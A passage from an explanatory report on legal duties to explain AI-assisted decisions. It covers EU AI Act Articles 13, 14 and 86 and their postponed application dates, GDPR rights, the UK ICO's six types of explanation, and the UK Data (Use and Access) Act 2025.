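A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets. This matters for contesting a decision, because a customer refused after receiving a good score has reason to doubt the company's explanation, and someone independent may need to compare it with what the system did.

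### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, lending and public benefits, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Several of the Act's articles directly concern explanation and oversight.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy and known limitations. The doctors and fraud analysts in the studies asked for similar information.

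Article 14 requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. That partly answers Elish and Green, but a company could satisfy the wording without measuring whether its overseers catch errors.

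Article 86 lets someone ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when a person made the decision with real independence, so it could help April if Herbert rejected her after considering the system's advice. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, with some exceptions. The biopsy aid's patients would probably have no claim under Article 86, since the aid would normally be classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because of that list.

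The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

| Duty | Who benefits | What it should let them do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 5(2) | Regulators and courts | Check that the organisation can demonstrate compliance | May 2018 |
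| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | People subject to automated decisions | Understand a decision well enough to challenge it | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The same people | Reach a human, give their view and contest the result | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations using the system | Interpret its output and use it appropriately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff who oversee it | Notice problems and override or stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
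| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by decisions based on listed systems | Learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably of little use before December 2027 |

The last date is less certain because Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other two. But Article 86 applies only to systems that count as high-risk, and the rules for classifying them are grouped with the postponed duties.

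None of these articles gives people a general right to recourse or settles who is morally to blame when a decision harms someone.

### The UK's approach

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has published guidance that helps organisations choose which types of explanation to give. The six types cover the rationale for a decision, who is responsible, the data used, fairness, safety and performance, and the system's impact.

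The ICO's *Task 1* tells organisations to prioritise rationale and responsibility explanations, since most people want to know why a decision was made and who made it. Organisations should then choose other types of explanation by considering the sector, the use and the possible impact on the individual, and record the reasons for their choice. A system that sorts complaints for a luxury shop needs much less explanation than one that decides which critically ill patients to treat first.

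For software that filters job applications, the ICO adds a fairness explanation. Its example is a model that learns to favour people from all-male schools because many past executives attended them. For software that helps radiologists find cancer, the ICO adds a safety and performance explanation, because an unexpected failure could seriously harm a patient.

Sector, use and impact are only a rough guide to what a particular person wants to do. Two applicants rejected by the same employer may have different purposes. One may suspect discrimination, while the other wants to know which qualification to get. The ICO acknowledges that its method reflects what the majority may want and that others could benefit from explanations the organisation did not prioritise. An employer could ask applicants what they want to know. Research is of little help with this because studies often question the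 system's users rather than the people affected. Mansi and colleagues, for example, interviewed doctors and teachers but not the patients and students their decisions would affect.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the law behind this guidance more than it changed how to choose explanations. It replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make significant decisions solely by automated means in many more circumstances, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO says all the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

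The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging this, organisations must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A loan officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would probably not count as meaningfully involved. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments but don't have to follow them, because the CJEU decided both after the UK had left the EU's legal system.
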